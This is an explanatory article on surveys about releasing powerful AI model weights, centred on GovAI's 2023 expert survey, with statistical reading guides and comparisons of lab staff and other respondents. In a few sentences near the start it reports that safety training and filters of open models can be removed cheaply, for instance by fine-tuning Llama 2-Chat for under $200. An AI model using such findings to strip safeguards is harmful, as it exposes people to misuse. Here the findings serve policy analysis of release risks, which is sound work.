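# Surveys of AI experts, lab staff and the public on releasing powerful model weights

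## Open model weights and how opinion surveys measure views on them

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, so that anyone can download them and run the model. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable ones on servers they control. Since 2023, researchers and pollsters have asked AI governance experts, staff of the companies that build powerful models, AI researchers at large, and voters whether companies should publish the weights of such models. Some surveys instead asked whether a model should pass a review before release, and people who cite the results often confuse the two questions.

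### What a company gives away

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by doing a very large amount of arithmetic on it. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. To set them, the developer runs the model on many examples while a training algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, and its main product is a file containing the weights. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put the usual size of this file at the time below 256 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

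To run the model, a person needs its weights, its architecture (the code that defines how the weights connect) and inference code, which uses both to produce outputs. A competent programmer can write inference code without much trouble, but few organisations can afford to produce a frontier model's weights from scratch, so the argument is mostly about the weights.

A person who has the weights can run the model on a private or rented machine without sending any data to the developer. That appeals to hospitals and banks, but it also means the developer can't see what people do with the model. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) for far less than the original training cost, and pass on the altered copy. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) examined these consequences in a 2024 report and noted in the *Background*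 chapter that the same cheap customisation serves both helpful and harmful purposes.

The main concern about releasing weights is that users can remove the safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests and close the accounts of abusers, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. Seger and colleagues mention that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Refusals trained into the weights take somewhat more work to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing. The largest open models have some protection because running and fine-tuning them requires expensive hardware and expertise.

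A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Mistral AI, a French company, published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. A company can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, but the owner of a downloaded copy chooses whether to install the fix, and someone exploiting the flaw will not install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a defining feature of open-weight risk that a company can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never withdraw them.

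Two terms in these surveys are ambiguous. The first is "open-sourcing", which most survey writers use to mean open-weight release. Strictly, the term also covers such things as training code, data and a permissive licence, and most models called open source lack some of these. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that advocates AI regulation, said in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023) that it had avoided the term "weights" because most respondents probably would not know it. The second is "powerful", which the surveys generally leave undefined. It presumably means near the frontier of capability at the time of the survey, but that frontier moves. A model that seemed powerful to a respondent in 2023 is now far behind it, and anyone can download a better one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed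 ones by about four months on average, according to *Open-weight models*, a tracking page by the research institute Epoch AI.

### Between secret and public

Developers have more than two choices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Four options matter most for reading the surveys:

- Internal use only: nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
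- Access through the company's interface: people send requests to the developer's servers by website, app or programming interface (API), and the developer can monitor them or cut them off.
- Staged release: the developer widens access step by step and watches for trouble in between. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- Open weights: anyone can download the model.

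Staged release is a schedule for widening access to a model, and it may or may not end in open weights. Developers can also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Why people disagree about it

Solaiman observes that concern about concentration of power is among the most prominent arguments for openness. If only a handful of rich companies can build such systems, and they also decide who may use them and how, they gain a great deal of influence over everyone else. Open weights reduce that influence, let outside researchers check a developer's claims and do safety research that requires looking inside the model, and let people adapt a model to languages and professions that the developer sees little profit in serving. Bengio and colleagues judge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk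 for models too weak to be dangerous.

For highly capable models, the worry is misuse, above all help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. For example, in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

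Defenders of openness have a good argument from the history of software: publishing code has tended to help the people who find and fix flaws more than those who exploit them. Seger and colleagues doubt that this applies to large models, because their flaws are slow to research and hard to fix, and nobody can make downstream users adopt the fix. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially", and recommended staged release and special access for researchers and auditors to keep part of the benefit of openness.

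Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what closed models, existing open models and search engines already make possible. Applying that test, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* (2024) advised against restricting open weights and in favor of building up the government's capacity to monitor them and respond. Bengio and colleagues point out that the test can miss cumulative risk, because a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount and together add a lot. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so a rule that binds only American companies would not affect them.

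*MAIAM* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones, though OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. The results of a survey of lab staff therefore depend a good deal on which labs the staff work for.

### How to read a survey number

Expert surveys on AI policy often use Likert items, which are statements that respondents rate by picking one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 51 experts, scored these answers -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. The answers can be summarized as total agreement, the percentage of respondents who chose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree", or as mean agreement, the average score, where 0 is neutral and 1 means "somewhat agree".

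The mean response doesn't show how divided a group is. On a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), the mean is 1 if everyone chooses "somewhat agree". It is also 1 if three quarters choose "strongly agree" and the other quarter "strongly disagree" (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2). Total agreement differs between the two cases, at 100% and 75%, but it counts "somewhat agree" the same as "strongly agree".

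"I don't know" answers can also make the percentage who agree and the mean give different impressions of support. Schuett and colleagues excluded these answers from the means but included them in the percentages. If six out of ten people strongly agree, two somewhat disagree and two don't know, total agreement is 60%, which seems moderate, but the mean for the eight who took a position is (12 − 2) / 8 = 1.25, which seems strong.

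How much any of these figures can show depends on how the respondents were recruited. For a probability sample, the pollster draws at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all residential addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) describes this method as expensive and as the gold standard of polling for decades. Many pollsters now use opt-in panels instead, which consist of people who have signed up to take online polls. The pollster weights their answers, counting members of under-represented groups for more and the others for less, until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

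Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. For example, people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. If that affects their view of open-sourcing, the results will still be biased after weighting. Opt-in panels also miss everyone without internet access, as Gallup warns. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared American surveys against 40 benchmark variables and found that probability samples were the most accurate and opt-in panels the least.

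Expert surveys often use a purposive sample, in which researchers choose people for their knowledge. This makes sense in a small field, because a random sample of the population would include hardly any experts. But the results then depend on which experts the researchers thought of.

The familiar "plus or minus three points" belongs to the probability sample. For a percentage, the usual 95% margin of error is

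margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. If a pollster drew many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would land within this distance of the true share. Pollsters usually put p at 0.5, where the margin is widest. AIPI's 2023 poll had 1,118 respondents, so the sum is 0.25 / 1,118 = 0.000224; the square root is 0.01495; and 1.96 times that is 0.0293, or about 2.9 percentage points.

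AIPI itself reported a margin of error of 3.2 points. The difference probably comes from weighting, which counts some respondents more than others and so makes the estimate less precise. A simple random sample of about 940 people would have the same margin. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. Margins are larger for subgroups, reaching 6.9 points for a group of 200 people within a larger poll.

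Strictly, the formula does not fit this poll either, because YouGov, which ran it for AIPI, recruits respondents from an opt-in panel. AAPOR, in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), restricts the margin to surveys in which everyone had a known chance of selection. The pollster Gary Langer made the same point at an AAPOR conference in May 2026, and Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR's view that a sampling margin for an opt-in sample "is misleading". Pollsters still publish such margins, and AAPOR (2016) listed the simple-random-sample formula among the common ways of calculating them. These margins are best read as minimums, because they cover random sampling error but not bad question wording or the ways people who join panels differ from others.

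The margin-of-error formula is meaningless for hand-picked experts. For n = 51 it gives 13.7 points, but it measures chance variation from random sampling, and these experts were not randomly sampled. The uncertainty that matters can't be calculated from n, because it depends on whether other researchers would have invited other people and whether invitees who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

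### Three different questions

Some surveys ask about openness, meaning whether companies should let anyone download powerful models. Others ask about pre-release review, in which the developer, an outside auditor or a government checks a model's risks before it is released in any form. Support for review implies very little about views on openness, because review can also apply to models that never leave the company's servers. A voter who wants every model audited may be happy to see the ones that pass on Hugging Face, while someone who wants weights kept private may still distrust a government office that licenses AI.

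Careful survey writers ask about auditing and open-sourcing separately. AIPI's September 2023 poll had one question on open-sourcing and another on a government organisation to audit AI. It published the results of the audit question in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. Schuett and colleagues likewise had separate statements on third-party audits and open-sourcing. However, their open-sourcing statement still combines openness with proof of safety, because it makes an exception for models that a lab can show to be sufficiently safe. A supporter of openness who wants proof first and an opponent who thinks no such proof is possible can therefore both choose "strongly agree".

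A few researchers have asked experts what restriction would achieve, such as how far it would lower the risk of a catastrophe. The answer is a forecast, which can be wrong, whereas answers to the other two questions are preferences. An expert's forecast also doesn't determine their preferences. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. An expert may think that withholding weights would give defenders only about that much extra time, and support it anyway because those months would be useful. Another may expect restriction to work but oppose it because of the power it would leave with a few companies.

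## The 2023 GovAI survey of AI safety and governance experts

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, surveyed experts about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to limit the risks. One of the survey's 50 statements was that these companies should not open-source powerful models without first showing that doing so is safe. Of the 51 experts who answered, 43 agreed, but most of the other statements got more agreement and hardly any got as much disagreement.

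### How the survey worked

Schuett and six colleagues ran the survey to learn which safety practices already had broad support among experts. They hoped that labs would adopt those practices voluntarily, and that standards bodies and legislators would later build on them. Each statement in the survey therefore proposes something that labs should do.

The researchers chose the experts by hand. They picked sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society and a small "other" group), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some experts from elsewhere. They judged expertise by criteria such as publications and role. They invited 92 people, of whom 51 (55.4%) responded. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AGI labs. Thirty-three let GovAI publish their names, including Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Irene Solaiman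 of Hugging Face, who had published her scale of release options in February 2023.

The survey ran online from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and took a median of 11 minutes. It opened by defining AGI as AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It defined "AGI labs" as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had the stated goal of building such systems, plus Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research. The statement on open-sourcing therefore applied to Meta, the large company most committed to open release, as well as to labs that already kept their best models closed. The opening definitions did not cover "open-source" or "powerful".

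The researchers drew the 50 statements from practices labs already followed or had announced, proposals in the literature and conversations with colleagues. Respondents rated the statements on the five-point agreement scale or chose "I don't know". They had to answer 30 and could skip the other 20, each of which 36 to 39 people answered. The open-sourcing statement was compulsory, so its figures cover all 51 respondents.

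On 5 May, while the survey was still open, GovAI held a one-hour online workshop for the people it had invited. Twenty-one came, and the hosts reminded them to fill in the survey. Some experts may therefore have answered after talking with the researchers and each other. The workshop was about how to create and implement good practices in general, and nothing suggests that it changed anyone's view of open-sourcing.

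The researchers preregistered their analysis plan and published their data, except for written answers and personal details. Anyone can check the count for each statement, but people outside GovAI can compare groups of respondents only through the group averages in the paper.

### The open-sourcing statement and its answers

The statement was that AGI labs "should not open-source powerful models" unless they can show it is "sufficiently safe" to do so. This places the burden of proof on the lab that wants to release the weights.

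The statement is titled "No open-sourcing" in the appendix, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" "to avoid misconceptions". The change was sensible, because under the old title, 84% agreement looks like support for a ban, which the statement did not propose.

The answers were as follows:

| Answer | Score | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | -2 | 1 | 2.0% |
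| Somewhat disagree | -1 | 6 | 11.8% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 14 | 27.5% |
| Strongly agree | 2 | 29 | 56.9% |
| I don't know | none | 0 | 0% |

The mean agreement works out as follows:

(1 × -2) + (6 × -1) + (1 × 0) + (14 × 1) + (29 × 2) = 64

64 / 51 = 1.25

That is a little above "somewhat agree". The median is 2, because more than half of the experts chose "strongly agree".

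Only one person was neutral on the open-sourcing statement, and nobody chose "I don't know", whereas 13 of the 51 respondents chose it for a statement about enterprise risk management (company-wide procedures for handling risk). Among the 33 statements with the lowest means, the open-sourcing statement had the smallest share of neutral and "I don't know" answers, so people without an opinion don't explain its fairly low mean. These experts had already formed their opinions by early May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2.

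### Where the statement ranked

A majority of the experts agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The exception was the statement on notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model. The average statement had a mean score of 1.39 and total agreement of 85.2%, so a figure of 84.3%, which would be striking in most surveys, was slightly below average here.

The open-sourcing statement ranked 37th out of 50 by mean agreement, joint 31st by total agreement, and 20th by the share of people who strongly agreed. Its rank by mean is lower because seven people (13.7%) disagreed, compared with 4.6% for the average statement. A statement that labs should treat major updates to a model like new models had the same rate of disagreement. Only two statements had higher rates: that labs should avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing one (16.2%), and that they should let researchers from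 other labs scrutinise their models before deployment (15.4%). Both were optional and fewer people answered them. Six people disagreed with each, so no statement had more people disagree with it than the one on open-sourcing.

These seven people strongly affect the ranking. If they had all been neutral, the scores would have totaled 72, the mean would have been 1.41, and the statement would have ranked 25th.

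The statement's exact rank is not very informative, because the means in this part of the list are very close together. If one person had switched from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the mean would have dropped to 1.18 and the statement would have tied for 39th. If the one person who strongly disagreed had switched to "strongly agree", the mean would have risen to 1.33 and the statement would have tied for 32nd. The statement's distance from the top of the list is much more reliable, since the five highest statements all had means of at least 1.76.

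### How it compares with other statements about release

Several other statements concern how labs should release models or research. Most describe ways to keep some control over a model without keeping its weights private permanently.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98.0% | 0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
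| Set safety restrictions on use | 98.0% | 0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Review research internally before publication | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.69 | 51 |
| Screen customers | 86.8% | 0% | 1.35 | 38 |
| Deploy in stages | 92.2% | 3.9% | 1.33 | 51 |
| Track all copies of model weights | 76.9% | 2.6% | 1.31 | 39 |
| **No unsafe open-sourcing** | **84.3%** | **13.7%** | **1.25** | **51** |
| Give independent researchers access | 84.3% | 5.9% | 1.22 | 51 |
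| Consider deploying only through an API | 76.5% | 7.8% | 1.19 | 51 |

The statements on checking a model before deployment received the most support. Fifty of the 51 experts agreed that labs should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models, and 43 of them strongly agreed. The statement on internal review before publication had 98% agreement. Its short title doesn't make this clear, but it concerns research papers rather than models. It addresses the worry that some findings are dangerous in themselves. For example, a paper on using AI to discover drugs might help someone design a chemical weapon.

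Only one person in the whole survey failed to agree that labs should commission audits, so at least six of the seven people who disagreed with the open-sourcing statement must have supported audits. Specialists could therefore want audits before deployment and still reject the rule on open-sourcing.

By the same arithmetic, at least six of the seven agreed that models should have "appropriate" safety restrictions after deployment, such as limits on who can use a model and how. This is more puzzling, because a lab can hardly enforce such restrictions on downloaded copies. Perhaps these respondents had hosted models in mind, or thought that a licence forbidding certain uses would be restriction enough. Some may even have rejected the open-sourcing statement because its exception seemed too generous. The survey did not collect their reasons.

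More respondents agreed with staged deployment than with the open-sourcing statement (47 compared with 43), but fewer agreed strongly (25 compared with 29). An expert could consistently support both, since the last stage of a deployment can be an open-weight release.

Tracking model weights is harder to combine with openness, because a lab that lets anyone download a model can't keep track of the copies. The statement on tracking weights had less total agreement than the one on open-sourcing (76.9% against 84.3%) but a higher mean (1.31 against 1.25). Of the 39 people who answered it, five were neutral and three did not know, which lowered total agreement. But the mean excludes the three who did not know, and only one person disagreed. Which of the two statements experts supported more therefore depends on the measure used.

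The statement on API access is the closest to a positive version of the one on open-sourcing. Fewer people agreed with it (39 of 51), even though it said only that labs "should strongly consider" this option, while the other statements said that labs should do something. The researchers listed this phrase among the survey's flaws and thought that agreement might have been lower with the usual wording. The open-sourcing statement may have had more support because it allows a lab to release a model it can show is safe, while the API statement has no such exception.

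### Why support was weaker

Schuett and colleagues noticed that the experts were less enthusiastic about specific deployment strategies than about safety restrictions in general. They suspected that the statements on staged deployment, API access and open-sourcing were too broad, since the right strategy may depend on the circumstances.

They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement across the survey as a whole. Both explanations can be right. It is easy to agree that labs should have "appropriate" restrictions, because everyone can imagine the restrictions they favour. An expert may hesitate to endorse a specific method of deployment if they can think of a case in which it would be wrong.

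The explanation that experts like an idea but think it depends on the case fits staged deployment well and open-sourcing less well. If all 51 experts had strongly agreed with a statement, its scores would have added up to 102. Staged deployment reached 68, and 22 of the 34 missing points were lost because people chose "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree", as one would expect from such experts. Open-sourcing reached 64, but 22 of its 38 missing points came from the seven people who disagreed.

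The open-sourcing statement already allows for different circumstances, so someone who thinks that labs should publish the weights of safe models and withhold those of dangerous ones can agree with it as written. Its generality alone therefore doesn't explain outright disagreement well. It is more likely that some of the seven objected to the burden of proof and wanted labs to be free to publish unless somebody could show a danger. This is a guess, though, and with only seven people, a few unusual readings of the statement could account for much of the disagreement.

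GovAI also invited the experts to name practices missing from its list, and they suggested 50. One suggestion was that labs should use responsible AI licences, which let people download a model but forbid certain uses, and other practices that allow degrees of openness. A more restrictive suggestion was to limit even API access to applications that the lab had vetted.

### What a lab would have to show

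The statement's exception matters only if a lab can meet it, and in 2023 there was no agreed way to do so. Participants in GovAI's workshop said the lack of good evaluation criteria, for example for audits and tests of dangerous capabilities, was an obstacle to creating best practices. They also listed open questions, including where to set risk thresholds and how to test a claim that an AI system is aligned (reliably does what its developers intend) in a way that could prove it false.

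Open-sourcing a model makes its safety harder to assess before release, because other people can alter the model afterwards. Seger and colleagues argued later in 2023 that good behaviour in a closed setting does not show that a model will be safe once its weights are public. They thought a lab should find out before release how easily users could remove the safeguards and what dangerous abilities they could add through further training. Testers would need to be able to fine-tune the model to do this. Where safeguards are easy to remove, Seger and colleagues thought it better for the model not to have the dangerous ability at all. They gave the example of Stability AI, which removed inappropriate pictures from the training data of later versions of its image generator because the safety filter was weak.

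### What the result established

Many of the AGI safety and governance specialists surveyed supported a default against open-sourcing powerful models. They included people at labs, universities and think tanks, and the differences between these groups on this statement were not statistically significant. The default was more contested than audits, risk assessments or restrictions on use. No statement in the survey proposed keeping all powerful models closed permanently.

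The figure also doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general. GovAI sought out people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and a reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) named over-representation of safety-minded respondents as a key limitation. The survey opened about six weeks after GPT-4's release, so respondents probably took "powerful" to mean models of roughly that level or the ones expected to follow. The researchers didn't say whether labs should adopt the practices immediately or only as they got closer to AGI, and they acknowledged that respondents may have assumed different dates.

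GovAI gave the open-sourcing result little attention at the time. *New Survey*, a summary of the findings that Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote for GovAI's blog on 5 June 2023, led with the five practices that had the highest mean scores: risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, safety restrictions and red teaming (attempts by outside testers to make a model misbehave). Its advice to labs and regulators was mostly about audits, dangerous capabilities and risk management, and did not mention open-sourcing.

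### How others have cited it

Later writers on open release have often turned to a different GovAI publication, by Seger and colleagues. The two are easy to mix up because both came from GovAI in 2023, both make openness depend on safety, and five of the seven people who wrote the survey paper also worked on the later one. The survey reported the opinions of 51 people, whereas Seger and colleagues argued for a position by weighing risks and benefits. They cited the survey to support know-your-customer checks, in which a lab vets people before giving them a model, but did not use its open-sourcing result.

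*AI Alignment* (2023), a long review of the field, relies on Seger and colleagues for its discussion of open-sourcing. They wrote that the risks of open-sourcing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, but added that they were not calling existing models too risky or predicting how risky the next generation would be. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) also relies on them, but it makes their conclusion sound firmer, saying they concluded that open-sourcing would probably bring an unacceptable level of risk in the near future. A statement that GovAI concluded open-sourcing is too dangerous could refer to their argument or to the survey, and neither supports quite so strong a claim.

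The idea of releasing weights only after safety has been demonstrated remains popular, though writers differ on the standard a model should meet. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends opening models only when there is credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* is stricter about models with powerful offensive abilities. It suggests that the case for wider distribution could begin once a model had passed rigorous tests to the satisfaction of "even the most safety-conscious experts". GovAI's statement is compatible with either standard.

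GovAI researchers also contributed to a later expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which asked how well 27 measures would reduce particular risks and whether they were technically feasible. The 2023 survey had asked only what labs should do.

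## How lab staff answered compared with academics and civil society

Of the 51 experts in GovAI's survey, 25 worked at AGI labs, the companies whose behaviour the statements were about. On average, they agreed with the open-sourcing statement about as much as academics and people from think tanks and nonprofits. But the groups were so small that the survey could easily have missed a real difference. No later poll seems to have asked lab staff about open weights, so these 25 answers remain the most direct evidence of their views.

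### The open-sourcing statement by employer

| | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Standard error | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Strongly agree | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Somewhat agree | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 25 | 11 | 11 |

The standard error measures how far an average would typically move if a new set of similar people answered. It is smaller when a group is larger or its members' answers are more alike.

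Schuett and colleagues published the mean and standard error for each group, but not the response counts. The counts in the table are the only ones that fit those figures and the totals for all 51 respondents. For example, the lab staff's mean of 1.24 implies that their 25 scores add up to 31, and their standard error of 0.25 implies that the squares of those scores add up to between 75 and 77.

Lab staff were more divided than academics and civil society respondents, which the means don't show. Sixteen of the 25 lab staff (64%) strongly agreed, compared with half of the 22 others. But four lab staff (16%) disagreed, compared with two of the others (9%). Lab staff account for more than half of the survey's seven dissenters.

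The paper gives two sizes for the smaller groups, with 13 academics and 13 people from civil society in its discussion but 11 of each in its tables of group means. It doesn't explain the difference, but respondents could tick more than one sector, so the tables probably assign people with two affiliations to one group or leave them out.

### How large a gap could the survey have missed?

Schuett and colleagues also compared lab staff with the 22 academics and civil society respondents combined, whose mean was 1.32 with a standard error of 0.19. The gap is 0.08. To find its margin of error, combine the two standard errors:

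√(0.25² + 0.19²) = 0.31

1.96 × 0.31 = 0.6

The data are therefore consistent with lab staff being anywhere from about 0.7 points less supportive than the others to about 0.5 points more supportive. Either would be a sizeable difference, since only one point separates "somewhat agree" from "strongly agree". The real uncertainty is larger, because GovAI picked the respondents by hand.

If the one lab employee who strongly disagreed had strongly agreed instead, the lab mean would have been 1.40, the highest of the three groups.

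It also matters which labs these people worked for, but the survey results include little information about that. Twelve of the respondents who let GovAI publish their names gave a lab as their affiliation, 11 of them Google DeepMind and one Anthropic. The other 13 lab employees are anonymous, so nobody outside GovAI can tell whether anyone from Meta answered, or whether Meta's staff shared their company's enthusiasm for open release.

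### Statements on which the groups looked further apart

The gap on open-sourcing was one of the smaller ones. On 36 of the other 49 statements, the means for lab staff and everyone else were further apart. Some of the wider gaps concerned release or outside control:

| Statement (shortened) | Lab staff | Everyone else | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
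| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Pause training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Consider deploying only through an API | 1.08 | 1.47 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 1.24 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Lab staff were cooler about telling a government before they deploy a model and about halting training when a model turns out to be dangerous. It is tempting to conclude that people resist limits on their own employer. But lab staff were much keener than the others on letting rival labs examine their models, which is also a limit, and a commercially awkward one. (Only 18 lab employees and 12 other people rated that statement, which was optional.)

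Lab staff were less keen than other respondents on releasing powerful models only through an API, though the gap is well within the margin of error. This is a little surprising, because several of these labs sell API access.

### Why none of the gaps was significant

Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any statement, although three of the gaps in the table are larger than their margins of error. The main reason is that they asked 50 questions, and testing that many calls for a stricter threshold on each one. A researcher who had asked only one of those three questions might have reported a significant difference.

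A result is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups don't really differ. Even if lab staff and everyone else think exactly alike, one comparison in 20 will look significant by luck, so fifty comparisons should produce about 2.5 false alarms. Across the whole survey, three gaps exceed their margin of error (all are in the table above), which is about as many as luck would produce.

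To guard against this, GovAI used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. It works as follows:

1. Put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. For 50 tests, that is 0.001.
3. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05 / 49, the one after that with 0.05 / 48, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure. That result and all the later ones count as not significant.

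A rough calculation from the means and standard errors gives p-values of about 0.009 for scrutiny by other labs, 0.01 for pausing and 0.02 for notifying a state actor. All three would be significant without the correction, but even the smallest is about nine times the threshold for the correction's first step. GovAI used chi-squared tests, which compare how many people in each group gave each answer, so its p-values will not match these exactly.

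The correction reduces false alarms but makes the survey more likely to miss real differences. With groups this small, the gap on open-sourcing would have had to be about one point to pass a threshold of 0.001. If lab staff had been half a point less supportive than everyone else, the survey would almost certainly have reported no significant difference. Schuett and colleagues warn that tests on samples of this size "may lack sensitivity". Their result is therefore weak evidence that the groups agree.

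### Did lab staff agree more overall?

The paper does report one significant difference between sectors. Across all 50 statements, mean agreement was 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues took this to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly.

An overall difference can be significant even when no individual difference is, because many small gaps in the same direction add up. But the test behind this result pooled all the ratings as if each came from a different person, when the 25 lab employees contributed more than 1,100 of them. Someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" does so repeatedly, so the data contain much less independent information than the same number of ratings from separate people would, and the p-values are too small.

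The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Averaging the 50 statement means in its table gives 1.42 for lab staff, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academia, which puts academics slightly ahead. Some discrepancy is normal because optional statements had fewer answers, but that can't plausibly bring academia down to the reported 1.16. One of the published test statistics looks wrong too. The Mann-Whitney U test counts pairs made up of one rating from each group. Even if all 25 lab employees and 13 people from civil society had rated every statement, there would be only 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs, but the paper reports a count of 1,106,715.

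The claim that lab staff were more supportive overall is therefore best not relied on until someone rechecks it. Even if it is correct, it does not apply to open-sourcing, because lab staff had the lowest mean of the three groups on that statement.

### Later studies of lab staff

No poll published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have asked lab staff whether companies should release the weights of powerful models. The closest study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is instead about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies at the time and four had done so before.

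The interviewers asked whether companies would make models that can speed up AI research available to the public. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected public deployment. These answers are predictions, and someone who expects secrecy may well oppose it. Many participants worried about powerful systems advancing in secret.

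Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth. That might affect views on open weights, because someone who expects sudden jumps in capability has more reason to fear an irreversible release. But Field and colleagues did not ask about this, and seven current employees would be too few to settle the question.

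AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has invited staff at six frontier labs to take an anonymous survey it developed with Coventry University. The questions cover what stops people from raising concerns inside their company, how managers assess those concerns, and which channels exist for disclosure. The listed topics don't include open weights, but a survey on that subject could adopt the same safeguards. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to rank companies.

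### The letters of July 2026

Two open letters appeared within a week of each other in July 2026. The letter from lab staff was not about open weights, and the letter about open weights came from companies, so the two can't be read as a poll of the industry on the subject.

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day's list of 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

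The letter doesn't mention weights. An employee could want governments to be able to slow the training of new models and also want companies to publish the models they already have. Signatories' views on pace also varied widely. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be well prepared. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI came closest to the openness debate, fearing that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

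A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people had the chance to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted a rough estimate by Andrew Trask, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages don't measure support for the letter. Some of the other employees disagreed with it, but others will not have seen it, or didn't care, or preferred to keep their names off a political document. Some who did sign may have felt encouraged because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed too.

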